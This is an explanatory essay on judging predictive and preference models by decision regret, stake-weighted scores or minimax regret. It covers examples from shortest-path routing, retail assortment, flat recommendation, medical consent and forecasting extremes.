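If the prediction favours the worse option, g is negative and the loss is greater than the stake. If it favours the better one, the loss is zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the stake. For example, with a stake of 500 and a predicted gap of 100 in the right direction, regret is zero but the SPO+ loss is 300. When all stakes equal 1, SPO+ is the same, apart from the scale of the predictions, as the hinge loss used to train support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier.

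Minimising SPO+ can still lead to the wrong decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it also minimises the SPO loss, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, if certain conditions hold. The main ones are that the true costs vary continuously over all possible values and are symmetric around their average, and that a single decision is best for the average costs. Least squares has the same guarantee without requiring symmetry.

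Symmetry is a demanding condition when a few cases have very high stakes. Suppose road 2 is one minute faster on nine days out of ten, but 30 minutes slower on the tenth because of an accident that the driver can't foresee. On average road 2 is 2.1 minutes slower, so the driver should take road 1. If g is the predicted advantage of road 1, the expected SPO+ loss is

0.1 × max(0, 30 − 2g) + 0.9 × max(0, 1 + 2g),

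which is lowest at g = −0.5. Training on SPO+ therefore sends the driver down road 2, with a mean regret of 3 minutes a day instead of 0.9. Least squares would predict the average gap of 2.1 and get the choice right. The substitute can thus fail on rare, costly cases, which are the main reason for using regret in the first place. Measuring the SPO loss itself would reveal the mistake.

### The shortest-path experiment

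Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated journeys across a five-by-five grid, from the north-west corner to the south-east, moving only south or east. Each method predicts the cost of each of the grid's 40 road segments from five features of the day, which could include the weather. The true costs are polynomials of the features, of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Three of the four methods can fit only linear formulas, so their formulas match the true costs less closely as the degree rises.

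The three linear methods minimise SPO+, squared error and absolute error respectively. The fourth method is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn curved relationships if it has enough data. Training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 records, and the costs either had no noise or varied at random by up to 50% in either direction. Elmachtoub and Grigas ran 50 simulations for each combination and tested every model on 10,000 new journeys. They measured total regret as a share of the total cost of the best routes.

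At degrees 1 and 2 the three linear methods did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. As the degree rose, SPO+ generally became the best method. The random forest matched it only with 5,000 records. With 100 or 1,000 records the forest was almost always the worst method, though it beat least squares at degrees 6 and 8 with 1,000 records. A similar experiment on choosing investments gave the same pattern, although the mismatch had to be larger before SPO+ did better than the other methods.

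SPO+ therefore had the largest advantage where the formula was too simple and there was too little data to fit a better one. Many preference models are in this situation, since they often add up a few weighted features and learn from a few dozen answers per person. But the simulation gave every method the true cost of every road segment for every past journey, and pairwise comparisons don't include such costs.

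### Scoring by regret without training on it

Someone who accepts regret as the right measure can still train models in the usual way. Scoring them by regret requires only the decisions that each finished model leads to on a set of test cases and the true costs of those decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas score all four methods by regret, although three of the methods ignore the decision during training. With the smaller training sets, they also use regret on separate records to decide how strongly to penalise large coefficients, for both least squares and SPO+.

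A developer can likewise fit several models by log loss and keep the one with the lowest regret. For the thousand choices, the developer would pick R over H without changing how either model was trained.

Decision-focused learning also trains the model on regret instead of prediction error. Mandi and colleagues point out that a model with no prediction error would also have no regret, so the two ways of training differ only because real models make errors. Training on prediction error keeps errors small overall, while training on regret allows large errors that don't change the decision in exchange for smaller errors near the point where the decision changes.

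Mandi and colleagues limit their survey to problems in which only the objective is uncertain and the constraints are known. A shop that mispredicts its shelf space may choose a range of goods that doesn't fit. Regret has no clear definition for a decision that can't be carried out, which limits its use in scoring models as well as in training them.

The case for scoring by regret is also stronger than the case for training on it. When the model class contains the true model, ordinary training can lead to lower regret than training on regret does, and a developer who scores by regret will find that out.

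### Cost, stability and bad inputs

Training on regret takes more computing. For each adjustment, SPO+ requires the program to solve the decision problem again for every record it uses, so thirty passes through 1,000 records require 30,000 solutions. Solving the problem is quick when the decision is to take the higher of two scores, but can be slow when it is to plan a delivery network. In *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, Spitzer and Sanson (2026) tried only a few settings of each training method because of the computing time.

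They also point out that such training can fail when the predictions are on the wrong scale. Rescaling the predictions leaves the SPO loss unchanged but affects training with SPO+, which compares 2ĉ with c. If the predicted costs are tiny compared with the true ones, the adjustment is nearly the same whatever the model predicted, so it contains no information about how to improve. If they are very large, training becomes imitation of the best decision. The program adjusts the model whenever its decision differs from the best one, by an amount that doesn't depend on how much worse the decision is. In the example of the thousand choices, a mistake about an operation would have no more influence on training than a mistake about a sandwich.

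The scale of the predictions can drift during training, so a setting that works at first may stop working later. Spitzer and Sanson's remedy is to rescale the predicted costs before each adjustment. One version gives every list of costs a length of 1, and the other keeps the length below a cap. Neither changes which decision is cheapest. They compared these versions on three simulated shortest-path problems, averaging over ten training runs:

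| Mean regret (%) | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with length 1 | SPO+ with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 15.29 | 21.24 | 15.40 | 15.40 |
| Problem 2 | 10.12 | 10.07 | 10.12 | 10.40 |
| Problem 3 | 19.79 | 8.43 | 7.67 | 8.50 |

On the first problem, training on SPO+ led to higher regret than training on squared error, and rescaling only removed this disadvantage. On the third, SPO+ more than halved the regret with or without rescaling. Another method, which estimates the direction of each adjustment by randomly changing the predicted costs, had a regret of 125.57% on the third problem, which fell to 13.10% when Spitzer and Sanson fixed the length at 1. However, the cap slightly raised the regret of SPO+ on the second and third problems. Spitzer and Sanson also tried three matching problems, on which every method had a regret between 88% and 93%.

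The program may also predict from false inputs, for example when a patient misreports whether they take their medicine. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) allows for this by changing the decision rule to minimise the predicted cost plus a penalty on the size of the decision. In a transport network, this favours spreading the traffic over several routes instead of relying on the one with the lowest predicted cost.

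They trained their penalty method and SPO+ on 100 clean records from a network with 30 links, then corrupted the inputs in 100 ways. Mean regret was 10.3 with their method and 32.5 with SPO+. On a network with 60 links, it was 7.8 and 28.6. When they kept the ordinary decision rule and made the predicted costs more pessimistic instead, regret on the smaller network was higher than with SPO+, mostly between 38 and 85.

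These results suggest that low regret on clean data offers little protection against bad inputs. The comparison includes no model trained on squared error, so it doesn't show that SPO+ is more fragile than ordinary training. The simulation may also favour the penalty. According to Caunhye and colleagues' formulas, the true costs vary around the same average whatever the inputs are, so a program does better the less it relies on those inputs.

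### What a shop should stock

Shops use preference models to decide which products to offer. The model predicts what customers will buy from any range, and the shop stocks the range with the highest predicted revenue. If the shop's aim is revenue, its regret is the revenue of the best possible range minus that of the range it chose. This regret measures the shop's loss, which may differ from its customers' loss.

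Most models of consumer choice assume that each customer gives every product a score and buys the one with the highest. Under this assumption, adding a product can take sales from the others but never increase them. Chen and Mišić (2019), in *Decision Forest*, describe an experiment by Dan Ariely that contradicts this. When 100 students could choose between an internet subscription to *The Economist* at $59 and a print-and-internet subscription at $125, 68 chose the first and 32 the second. When a print-only subscription at $125 was added, nobody chose it, but 84 students chose the print-and-internet subscription and only 16 the internet one.

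Revenue per student rose from $80.12 to $114.44. A conventional model could correctly predict that nobody would buy the print-only subscription, but it would then have to predict unchanged sales of the other two subscriptions, and so revenue of $80.12 with or without the print-only one. A publisher who followed the model and left out the print-only subscription would forgo $34.32 per customer.

Chen and Mišić's own model, the decision forest, can represent such behaviour. It divides customers into types, and each type chooses by following a tree of questions about which products are on offer. One type might buy the print-and-internet subscription if a print-only subscription is also offered, and the internet-only subscription otherwise.

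They compared five models on supermarket sales in 30 product categories, using data from the first two weeks of 2007. They measured accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which a model's log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the actual sales shares. The average divergence was 0.0172 for the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. It was 0.0126 for a model based on customers' rankings of the products, and 0.0060 for the decision forest. The decision forest had the lowest divergence, or tied for it, in 28 of the 30 categories, but it was the least accurate of the five models for diapers.

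A retailer can't tell from these figures how much a better model is worth. Reducing the divergence from 0.0172 to 0.0060 could be worth a great deal if it changes which products the shop stocks, but is otherwise worth nothing. In this test, Chen and Mišić also divided the sales records at random, so the models mostly predicted new purchases from ranges already in the training data. To improve its range, a shop needs predictions for ranges it has never offered.

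Even a perfect fit to past sales may not settle what those predictions should be. Suppose a shop sells a premium product at $10, a standard one at $6 and a budget one at $4. It has tried selling the premium product alone, the premium and standard products together, and all three. Two models divide its customers as follows, listing only the products that each type is willing to buy, in order of preference:

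| Customers' preferences | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium only | 20% | 20% |
| Standard, then premium | 20% | 0% |
| Standard, then budget | 10% | 0% |
| Standard only | 0% | 30% |
| Budget, then standard | 20% | 0% |
| Budget, then standard, then premium | 0% | 20% |
| Budget only | 20% | 20% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

Both models predict exactly the same sales of every product in all three past ranges. They disagree about what would happen if the shop dropped the standard product:

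| Revenue per customer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Premium and standard | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| All three | $5.40 | $5.40 |
| Premium and budget | $6.00 | $3.60 |

Under Model 1, customers who can't find the standard product mostly buy the premium one, so dropping it raises revenue by $0.60. Under Model 2, all of them leave, and revenue falls by $1.80. No measure of fit to the past sales can distinguish between the two models.

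*The Value of Robust Assortment Optimization Under Ranking-based Choice Models* (Sturt, 2021) studies this problem in general. Customers can rank n products in around n! ways, or about 3.6 million for ten products, but a shop has usually tried only a few ranges of products. Many different mixtures of customers can therefore fit its sales data.

In one set of simulations, each past range contained all products above a certain price, as in the example. Sturt fitted a ranking-based model to the sales and found the range with the highest predicted revenue. He then calculated the best and worst changes in revenue from switching to this range from the best past one, under any model that fitted the sales equally well. When the fitted model favoured a new range, the worst-case loss exceeded the best-case gain in more than 98% of cases. The average best case was a gain of 6.56% and the average worst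 case was a loss of 21.71%.

The simulations compare the size of the possible gains and losses, not their likelihood, and the worst case may involve a strange mixture of customers, so the 98% doesn't mean that the new range usually loses money. They do show, though, that a model's good fit can be weak evidence that a decision made with it is good. Sturt also proves that, when the past ranges have this structure, no new range is certain to beat the best of them. But in some simulations with other past ranges, only two in each, he found a new range that would raise revenue under every model that fitted the data.

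These results weaken the case for judging by predictive accuracy, but they also pose a problem for judging by regret. The shop can't calculate either model's regret from its sales records, because it doesn't know what the untried range would earn. It could find out by offering the premium and budget products for a week. To limit the risk of such trials, Sturt suggests choosing the range with the highest possible revenue among those whose worst-case revenue stays above a floor. In the example, a floor of $5 would rule out the trial and a floor of $3.50 would allow it.

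### Whether a low-regret model describes people

A model with low regret may still be wrong about what people want. The model with a single probability for sandwiches and operations had lower regret when trained on decisions, but it implied that people prefer the more expensive sandwich, which was false in all 990 cases. It would mislead anyone who used it to plan a sandwich menu or to explain to customers what they value.

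The two-road example has the same problem. Drivers who rely on the prediction that road 2 costs x all take the correct road. But a planner who used that prediction to decide whether to widen road 2 would estimate its cost in the heaviest traffic as 2, when it is 16. This is the argument from reuse, and it applies especially to models trained only on regret, because nothing in their training keeps their predictions close to the data when errors wouldn't change the decision.

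Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the two losses:

combined loss = SPO loss + λ × squared error,

where λ sets how much accuracy counts. For the two roads, many lines have no regret, and even a very small λ favours the most accurate of them. That line is close to 6.4x − 5.4, which still reaches 1 at x = 1. Its mean squared error is 9.4, about half that of the cruder line, and the gain in accuracy costs almost nothing in regret. As λ increases, the crossing point moves back towards 0.66 and drivers start to take the wrong road again.

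The combination helps here because several models lead to equally good decisions. This isn't so when the model has a single probability for both sandwiches and operations. It must then get one group wrong whatever the value of λ, and λ only determines which group.

A combined loss is also practical for preference models, because developers often have many comparisons that show only which option a person preferred, and a few for which they also know how much worse a wrong choice would be. They can apply log loss to all the comparisons and add regret for those few.

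## The case for judging by worst-case regret

The shop considering dropping its standard product can't calculate the regret of doing so, but it can work out the most it could lose. If one of the two models that fit its sales is right, the shop forgoes at most $0.60 per customer by keeping all three products and at most $1.80 by dropping the standard one, so a cautious shopkeeper would keep all three.

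In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) apply this reasoning to people whose true utility is only partly known. They judge a decision by the largest regret the evidence still allows, and ask further questions only to reduce that regret.

### Bounding the regret

Let U be the set of utility functions that fit everything the person has said so far. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most by which x could turn out worse:

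R(x, x′) = max of u(x′) − u(x), over all u in U.

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise regret against its most damaging rival:

MR(x) = max of R(x, x′), over all available x′.

Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any option offers:

MMR = min of MR(x), over all available x.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes maximum regret as the loss if an adversary could choose the person's utility function from U.

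Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares about how near it is to work (x₁) and how quiet it is (x₂), each rated out of ten. The utility of a flat is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, and the letting agent knows only that w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Flat A is next to the office on a noisy street and is rated (10, 0). Flat B is remote and silent, rated (0, 10), and flat C is fair on both, rated (6, 6).

A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 6 whatever w is. A's maximum regret is 4, at w = 0.3, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 7. B's maximum regret is also 4, at w = 0.7. C's maximum regret is only 1, at the two ends of the range, where the best flat is worth 7, so the agent should recommend C.

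The same method can grade a model that makes a single prediction. A model that estimates w at 0.65 leads to flat A and scores 4, while one that estimates 0.5 leads to flat C and scores 1. If w is 0.65, the first model gets the worse score even though its estimate is exactly right. Maximum regret therefore measures how well the evidence supports a decision, which can differ from how well the decision turns out.

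### Asking until the decision is settled

If the minimax regret is too high, the agent can ask questions:

1. Compute the minimax regret over U.
2. If it is no higher than a chosen tolerance, recommend the option that achieves it and stop.
3. Otherwise ask the question that promises to lower it most, remove from U every utility function that conflicts with the answer, and go back to step 1.

An answer can only shrink U, so minimax regret never rises. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) point out in *RIGA* that once minimax regret reaches zero, the recommended option is certain to be the best one for that person.

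Suppose the client prefers A to B, so w is at least 0.5, and then prefers C to A, so w is at most 0.6.

| What the agent knows | MR of A | MR of B | MR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w from 0.3 to 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| w from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| w from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Minimax regret is now zero because C is the best flat at every remaining value of w. The agent can choose C without knowing which of those values is correct.

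The first question halved the range of w but left minimax regret at 1, and would have done so whichever flat the client preferred. A common rule for choosing questions, the current solution strategy, avoids this by comparing the option with the lowest maximum regret against the option that produces that regret. Here the agent would start with C and A. If the client preferred A, w would be at least 0.6 and the agent could stop after one question, whereas an agent who starts with A and B always needs two. If the client preferred C, a second question comparing C with B would be enough to decide.

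Braziunas and Boutilier tested a version of this strategy on simulated customers renting a car. The car had 26 attributes, which allowed about 61 billion combinations, and the utility model had 378 unknown quantities. Most of their methods for choosing questions cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, far too few to determine all 378 quantities.

The exception matters for preference models because it was the method that asked only for comparisons between partial descriptions of cars. These comparisons helped a lot during the first ten or so questions and less afterwards. The other methods also asked whether the customer would prefer a given outcome to a gamble between a better and a worse one. Such questions are harder to answer, but they reveal how strongly the customer prefers one outcome to another as well as which one they prefer.

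Zilberstein and colleagues object that the method gives a bound on regret after the answers are in, but no bound beforehand on the number of questions needed to reach a target. A modest tolerance can reduce that number considerably. Benabbou and colleagues simulated someone choosing up to 50 of 100 items with five objectives. When they raised the tolerance from 0 to 0.3, the average number of questions fell from 43 to 14, while the shortfall from the best selection rose only from 0.09% to 0.21%.

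### Learning the weights or learning the decision

Many researchers instead choose questions that reveal as much as possible about the weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compared the two approaches on simulated robots. They had noticed that very different weights often lead a self-driving car to take the same path, so the answer to a question can reveal a lot about the weights without changing what the car does.

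In each round, a simulated user saw two paths and said which was better, with mistakes more likely when the paths were nearly equal. The entropy method chose the pair that would give the most information about the weights. The regret method chose the pair where mistaking one path for the other would be worst, after discounting weights that earlier answers had made unlikely. Wilde and colleagues measured how much worse the resulting path was than the user's best path, as a share of the best path's cost, over 200 runs of ten questions.

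With a car described by four features, the entropy method came closer to the true weights, but the two methods' paths were about equally good. The regret method was ahead between the second and eighth questions and slightly behind in the last two. When Wilde and colleagues added more features, the entropy method improved little after the sixth question and finished with a median error of about 0.05, while the regret method's mean and median errors were close to zero by the eighth question.

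The largest difference was for a mobile robot with 19 weights, most of them for areas the user wanted the robot to seek or avoid. Both methods estimated the weights equally badly, but the regret method found the best path in nearly all runs within five questions. The entropy method's mean error was still about 0.15 after eight.

The regret method's questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% under the entropy method, because the paths on offer differed more in cost. But this advantage depends on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake for them, and Wilde and colleagues tested no human users.

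They also checked whether success in one traffic scene predicted success in others. For the four-feature car, path error in new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with error in the weights. This weakens the claim that low regret does not carry over to new decisions, though the new scenes differed only in where the other car started. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted success on new routes.

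More recent work in robotics still aims to learn the weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both choose the question whose answer gives the most information about them. Regret-based questioning has continued in database search, where *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) shows people a few attributes at a time and can stop early with a recommendation based on the utilities that are still possible.

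*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses different reasoning to reach a method close to the regret method. Its algorithm keeps an interval for the score gap in every possible comparison and queries the comparison where the sign of the gap is most in doubt. If the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 4, the doubt is 1, the smaller of the endpoints' distances from zero. That number is also the minimax regret of choosing between the two options, if score gaps are treated as utility gaps.

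The paper analyses a case with d comparisons, all with a clear winner except one, which has a small gap ε. The number of answers needed grows as d + 1/ε² with this algorithm and as d/ε² with a method that always asks where its estimate is least precise. This algorithm needs fewer answers because it doesn't keep asking about the clear comparisons. With ten comparisons and a gap of 0.1, it needs 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

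### How far to trust the worst case

Minimax regret is attractive because it needs no probabilities over utilities. The letting agent may have good reason to think that w is between 0.3 and 0.7 but no idea which values in that range are more likely.

Minimax regret also guards against rare disasters. Suppose treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 by 1 for almost every set of values a patient might have, but worse by 500 for one set, which the doctor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Treatment 1 then has an average regret of 0.5 and treatment 2 about 1, so averaging favours treatment 1. But if the true probability is 1 in 100, treatment 1 has an average regret of 5. Few doctors could tell those two probabilities apart from a patient's answers to a few questions. Minimax regret favours treatment 2 in both cases.

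The same caution can greatly increase average regret when the worst case is unlikely. Suppose the agent has seen many similar clients, and 95% of them had a w of 0.68 and 5% had a w of 0.3. Flat A would then have an average regret of 0.2, and flat C would have one of 0.81. Minimax regret still selects C, which quadruples the average regret to protect one client in twenty. It would select C even if only one client in a million had a w of 0.3, as long as the agent could not rule that value out.

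Adding an option can also change the agent's recommendation, even if the agent does not recommend the new option. If w is between 0.55 and 0.7 and only A and C are on offer, their maximum regrets are 0.5 and 1, so the agent recommends A. Adding a flat at (4, 10) raises A's maximum regret to 1.2, because the new flat would be much better than A at w = 0.55. The new flat's maximum regret is also 1.2, while C's is still 1, so the agent now recommends C. It seems odd that a flat the agent advises against should change its recommendation from A to C.

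Mistaken answers are a more practical problem. If a hurried client says they prefer B to A and then A to C, their answers imply that w is at most 0.5 and at least 0.6. No utility function fits both answers, so the agent cannot compute regret. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, and Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, both criticise regret methods for this. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), which also narrows a set of possible utilities, still assumes that people never answer wrongly.

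A mistake that contradicts nothing is worse, because it goes unnoticed. If w is really 0.65 and the client mistakenly says that C is better than A, the agent will report a regret of zero for C when it is actually 0.5.

Zilberstein and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to assume that each answer is right only to within some margin of utility. With a margin of 0.5, the client's two original answers imply that w is between 0.475 and 0.65, and C has a maximum regret of 0.5 instead of zero. This guarantee is weaker, but it still holds if the client makes small mistakes. The margin doesn't help when people change their minds. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that carefully chosen questions had a clear advantage over random ones when simulated people had fixed preferences and answered without error, and a smaller advantage when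 their preferences shifted substantially partway through.

Computing minimax regret can also be slow, because in principle it requires comparing every pair of options. This takes little time with a short list, and Braziunas and Boutilier needed only about a second per question even for the rental cars. But when Benabbou and colleagues used a utility formula that lets objectives interact, an exact method ran past their 30-minute limit with four or more objectives. Their own method took six to eight seconds and came within 0.5% of the best selection. It is fast because it computes regret only over a small pool of promising selections, so its bound doesn't cover every selection the person could have made.

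### Averaging over the remaining utilities

The Bayesian alternative is to put a probability distribution over the possible utilities, update it after each answer, and minimise expected regret:

expected regret of x = average of [u(best option) − u(x)], weighted by the probability of each u.

The utility of the best option doesn't depend on what the agent recommends, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility. An extra flat therefore can't reverse the order of A and C on this approach. If every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the expected regrets are 1.25 for A and B and 0.25 for C, so the Bayesian agent also recommends C.

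Contradictory answers are not a problem here. Wilde and colleagues' program, for example, assumes each answer has an 85% chance of being right, so an answer makes some weights less likely without excluding any. The client's two answers lower the expected regret of C from 0.25 to about 0.12. But C's maximum regret over all values with nonzero probability stays at 1 however many answers agree, so anyone using a purely worst-case method must at some point decide which utilities to discard.

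A Bayesian agent can still ask the wrong questions if it chooses them by how much information they provide. In the example of the three flats, if answers are error-free, comparing A with B yields one bit of information about w, the most any yes-or-no question can, but leaves expected regret at 0.25. Comparing C with A yields 0.81 bits but halves expected regret on average. Choosing questions by information and choosing them by their expected value for the decision therefore lead to different questions here, although *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* likens the two methods. A worst-case agent would also compare C with A, so the advantage of asking about the decision instead of the weights doesn't depend on preferring the worst case to the average.

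Defenders of minimax regret reply that the Bayesian agent needs a source for its probabilities. Braziunas and Boutilier recommend minimax regret when information about how utilities are distributed is hard to get. In such cases a Bayesian must make up a starting distribution, and the recommendation may still depend on it after a few answers. The Bayesian method also doesn't always need less computation, since Defresne and colleagues report that training it takes a lot of computation too.

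The reply is convincing for an agent's first client but much less so for its thousandth, because earlier clients' answers provide a reasonable starting distribution. But this distribution will be least reliable for unusual clients, and an average gives them little weight. As a compromise, Braziunas and Boutilier suggest using probabilities to decide what to ask and maximum regret to decide what to recommend. If the probabilities were wrong, the client would answer some unnecessary questions, but the bound on what they could lose would still hold.

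## The case for weighting predictive scores by what is at stake

An evaluator can take stakes into account without giving up predictive scores. The middle view keeps a predictive loss, such as log loss, and lets costly cases count for more. If s is the stake of a case and p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, then

stake-weighted log loss = sum of s × (−ln p) / sum of s.

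In the thousand choices, a mistake about an operation now counts 500 times as much as a mistake about a sandwich. This separates models R and H, which have the same ordinary log loss:

| | Model R | Model H | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.325 |
| Stake-weighted log loss | 0.109 | 1.94 | 0.142 |
| Mean regret | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 |

Model M also moves ahead of H, so the order is now the same as under regret.

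For choices between two options, the weighted error rate always ranks models in the same order as mean regret, because it equals mean regret divided by the mean stake. Weighted log loss can rank them differently because it also depends on confidence. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.51 to the right option in all ten operations, while another gives 0.99 in nine of them and 0.4 in the tenth. The first model has no regret and the second has a total regret of 500, yet the second has a much lower log loss (0.10 against 0.67). Weighting doesn't change these log losses, because all ten stakes are equal.

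Whether this is a fault depends on what the ten operations represent. If they are the only ones the model will be used for, regret is the better measure. But if they are a sample from thousands of future operations, a model that barely favours the right option in all ten may well favour the wrong one in the next, and its low confidence is a useful warning.

### Which weights are safe

Weights keep a score proper if they depend only on facts that are fixed before the person chooses and that the model can use. Suppose the true probability that a patient would refuse an operation is p, and the model predicts x. With a fixed weight w, the expected log loss is

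w × [−p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x)].

Since w multiplies the whole expression, the best forecast is x = p whether w is 1 or 500.

This no longer holds when the weight depends on the answer. If the evaluator gives refusals a weight of w₁ and consents a weight of w₀, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is

x = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

If the true chance of refusal is 1% and refusals count 100 times as much as consents, the forecast with the best expected score is 1/1.99, or about 50%. A forecaster who honestly reports 1% therefore scores worse on average than one who exaggerates the risk fiftyfold. The same is true of the Brier score.

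The exaggeration can do harm when someone acts on the forecast. Suppose overlooking a refusal is a loss of 100 and a needless second conversation with the patient is a loss of 1. The doctor should then have the conversation if the chance of refusal is above 1 in 101. For a patient whose true chance is 0.1%, the conversation adds an expected loss of about 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.1, so the doctor should skip it. But the best-scoring forecast for this patient is 9%, well above the threshold, so a doctor who relied on it would have the conversation. The error arises because the losses are counted twice, in the weights and again in the threshold.

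A doctor who had the conversation only when the forecast was above 50% would make the right decisions with the distorted forecasts, because those forecasts exceed 50% exactly when the true chance exceeds 1 in 101. Weighting by outcome is therefore harmless if everyone who uses the forecasts knows that they aren't probabilities.

Even weights based on facts fixed in advance can distort a forecast if the model has no access to those facts. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and that 90% of these want the operation, compared with 50% of the others. The evaluator gives the severely ill a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1, but the model can't tell which patients are severely ill. Overall, 70% of patients want the operation, but the model would get the best weighted score by forecasting 86% for every patient.

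Outcome weights can also be used legitimately, to correct a test set that has the wrong mix of outcomes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses them when an illness is more or less common in the test data than among the patients the model will see. If half the test patients are ill but only 1% of future patients will be, each ill patient gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each healthy one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. These weights turn a forecast of 50% into one of 1%, which is correct for the new population. The method assumes that ill patients have the same symptoms in both populations, and that healthy patients do too.

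### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, which gives every other case a weight of zero. In 2012, six Italian scientists and an official received six-year prison sentences for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people in 2009. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who had predicted an earthquake every week would have been safe from such a charge. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce the problem that careful forecasters look bad if the public only examines their record on extreme events.

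They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated observations. An honest forecaster knows the average around which each observation will vary and predicts that average. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all observations, the honest forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. But among the highest 5% of observations, the honest forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61. The reversal occurs only when outcomes are hard to predict. When the forecaster's information accounts for most of the variation, the honest forecasts have lower error on the extreme cases too.

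Preference models can have the same problem, because people's answers are often hard to predict. If a hospital tested a model only on patients who later complained about their treatment, a model that predicted refusal for everyone would score well. The hospital could safely test only on major operations, because it knows which operations are major before anyone answers.

Selecting cases by forecast instead of outcome doesn't always solve this. Lerch and colleagues consider it safe to group cases by forecast when checking calibration, but two competing forecasters may be able to influence which cases count. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a weather agency that wants to know whether its expensive system B predicts heavy rain better than its cheap system A. B's operators see A's forecasts before issuing their own.

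- If the agency counts only the hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's operators should always forecast as though heavy rain were certain.
- If it counts the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can raise a forecast to 20 whenever they expect that number to beat A's.
- If it counts only the hours for which A forecast at least 20 mm, they can't gain by exaggerating, but A's operators can avoid the contest by never forecasting more than 19.9.

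Taggart solves this by keeping every hour and splitting the score. For a forecast x, an observation y and a cut-off a, the squared error (x − y)² divides into one part for values below a and another for values above it. With a cut-off of 20 mm, a forecast of 26 mm followed by 23 mm of rain has a squared error of 9, all in the upper part. A forecast of 15 mm followed by 23 mm has a squared error of 64, with 9 in the upper part and 55 in the lower. Each part is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true mean, so neither rewards exaggeration.

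These parts are sums of regrets. Suppose each user takes precautions if the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, and the regret from a wrong decision is twice the distance between that threshold and the actual rainfall. With a forecast of 15 and rainfall of 23, everyone whose threshold lies between the two wrongly fails to act. The regrets of users with thresholds from 20 to 23 add up to the 9, and those of users with thresholds from 15 to 20 add up to the 55. Taggart thus weights decision thresholds, as proper scoring rules for probabilities do, rather than cases. The same split would suit a preference model that predicts how much better one option is than another, such as the difference in healthy years between two treatments. An evaluator could then give more weight to large differences without selecting the cases where the difference turned out to be large.

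Forecasters have developed similar scores for full probability distributions. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the honest forecaster again ranked above the extremist under three such scores. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for these methods, warns that some weight functions make the score improper. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes scores tailored to a particular decision maker's utility.

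### Weighting the training pairs

Developers can use stakes as weights in training as well as in testing. Under log loss, the adjustment that a pair of options causes is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the better option, regardless of the stake. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pairs. In one, the better option is ahead by 10 and the model gives it a probability of about 0.50. In the other, the better option is ahead by only 0.01 and the model gives it a probability of about 0.08. The trivial pair therefore causes a larger adjustment than the important one (0.92 compared with 0.50).

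To correct this, they multiply the loss on each pair by

weight = 1 + λ × gap / average gap,

where the average is over the pairs the program is currently training on, and λ is 0.5 or 1. If the two pairs were the whole batch and λ were 1, the weights would be about 3 for the important pair and 1 for the trivial one, and the adjustments would be 1.50 and 0.93. The important pair now has 1.6 times the influence of the other, although its stake is 1,000 times as large. Weights equal to the gap itself would give it about 540 times the influence. The constant 1 in the formula makes the correction quite mild.

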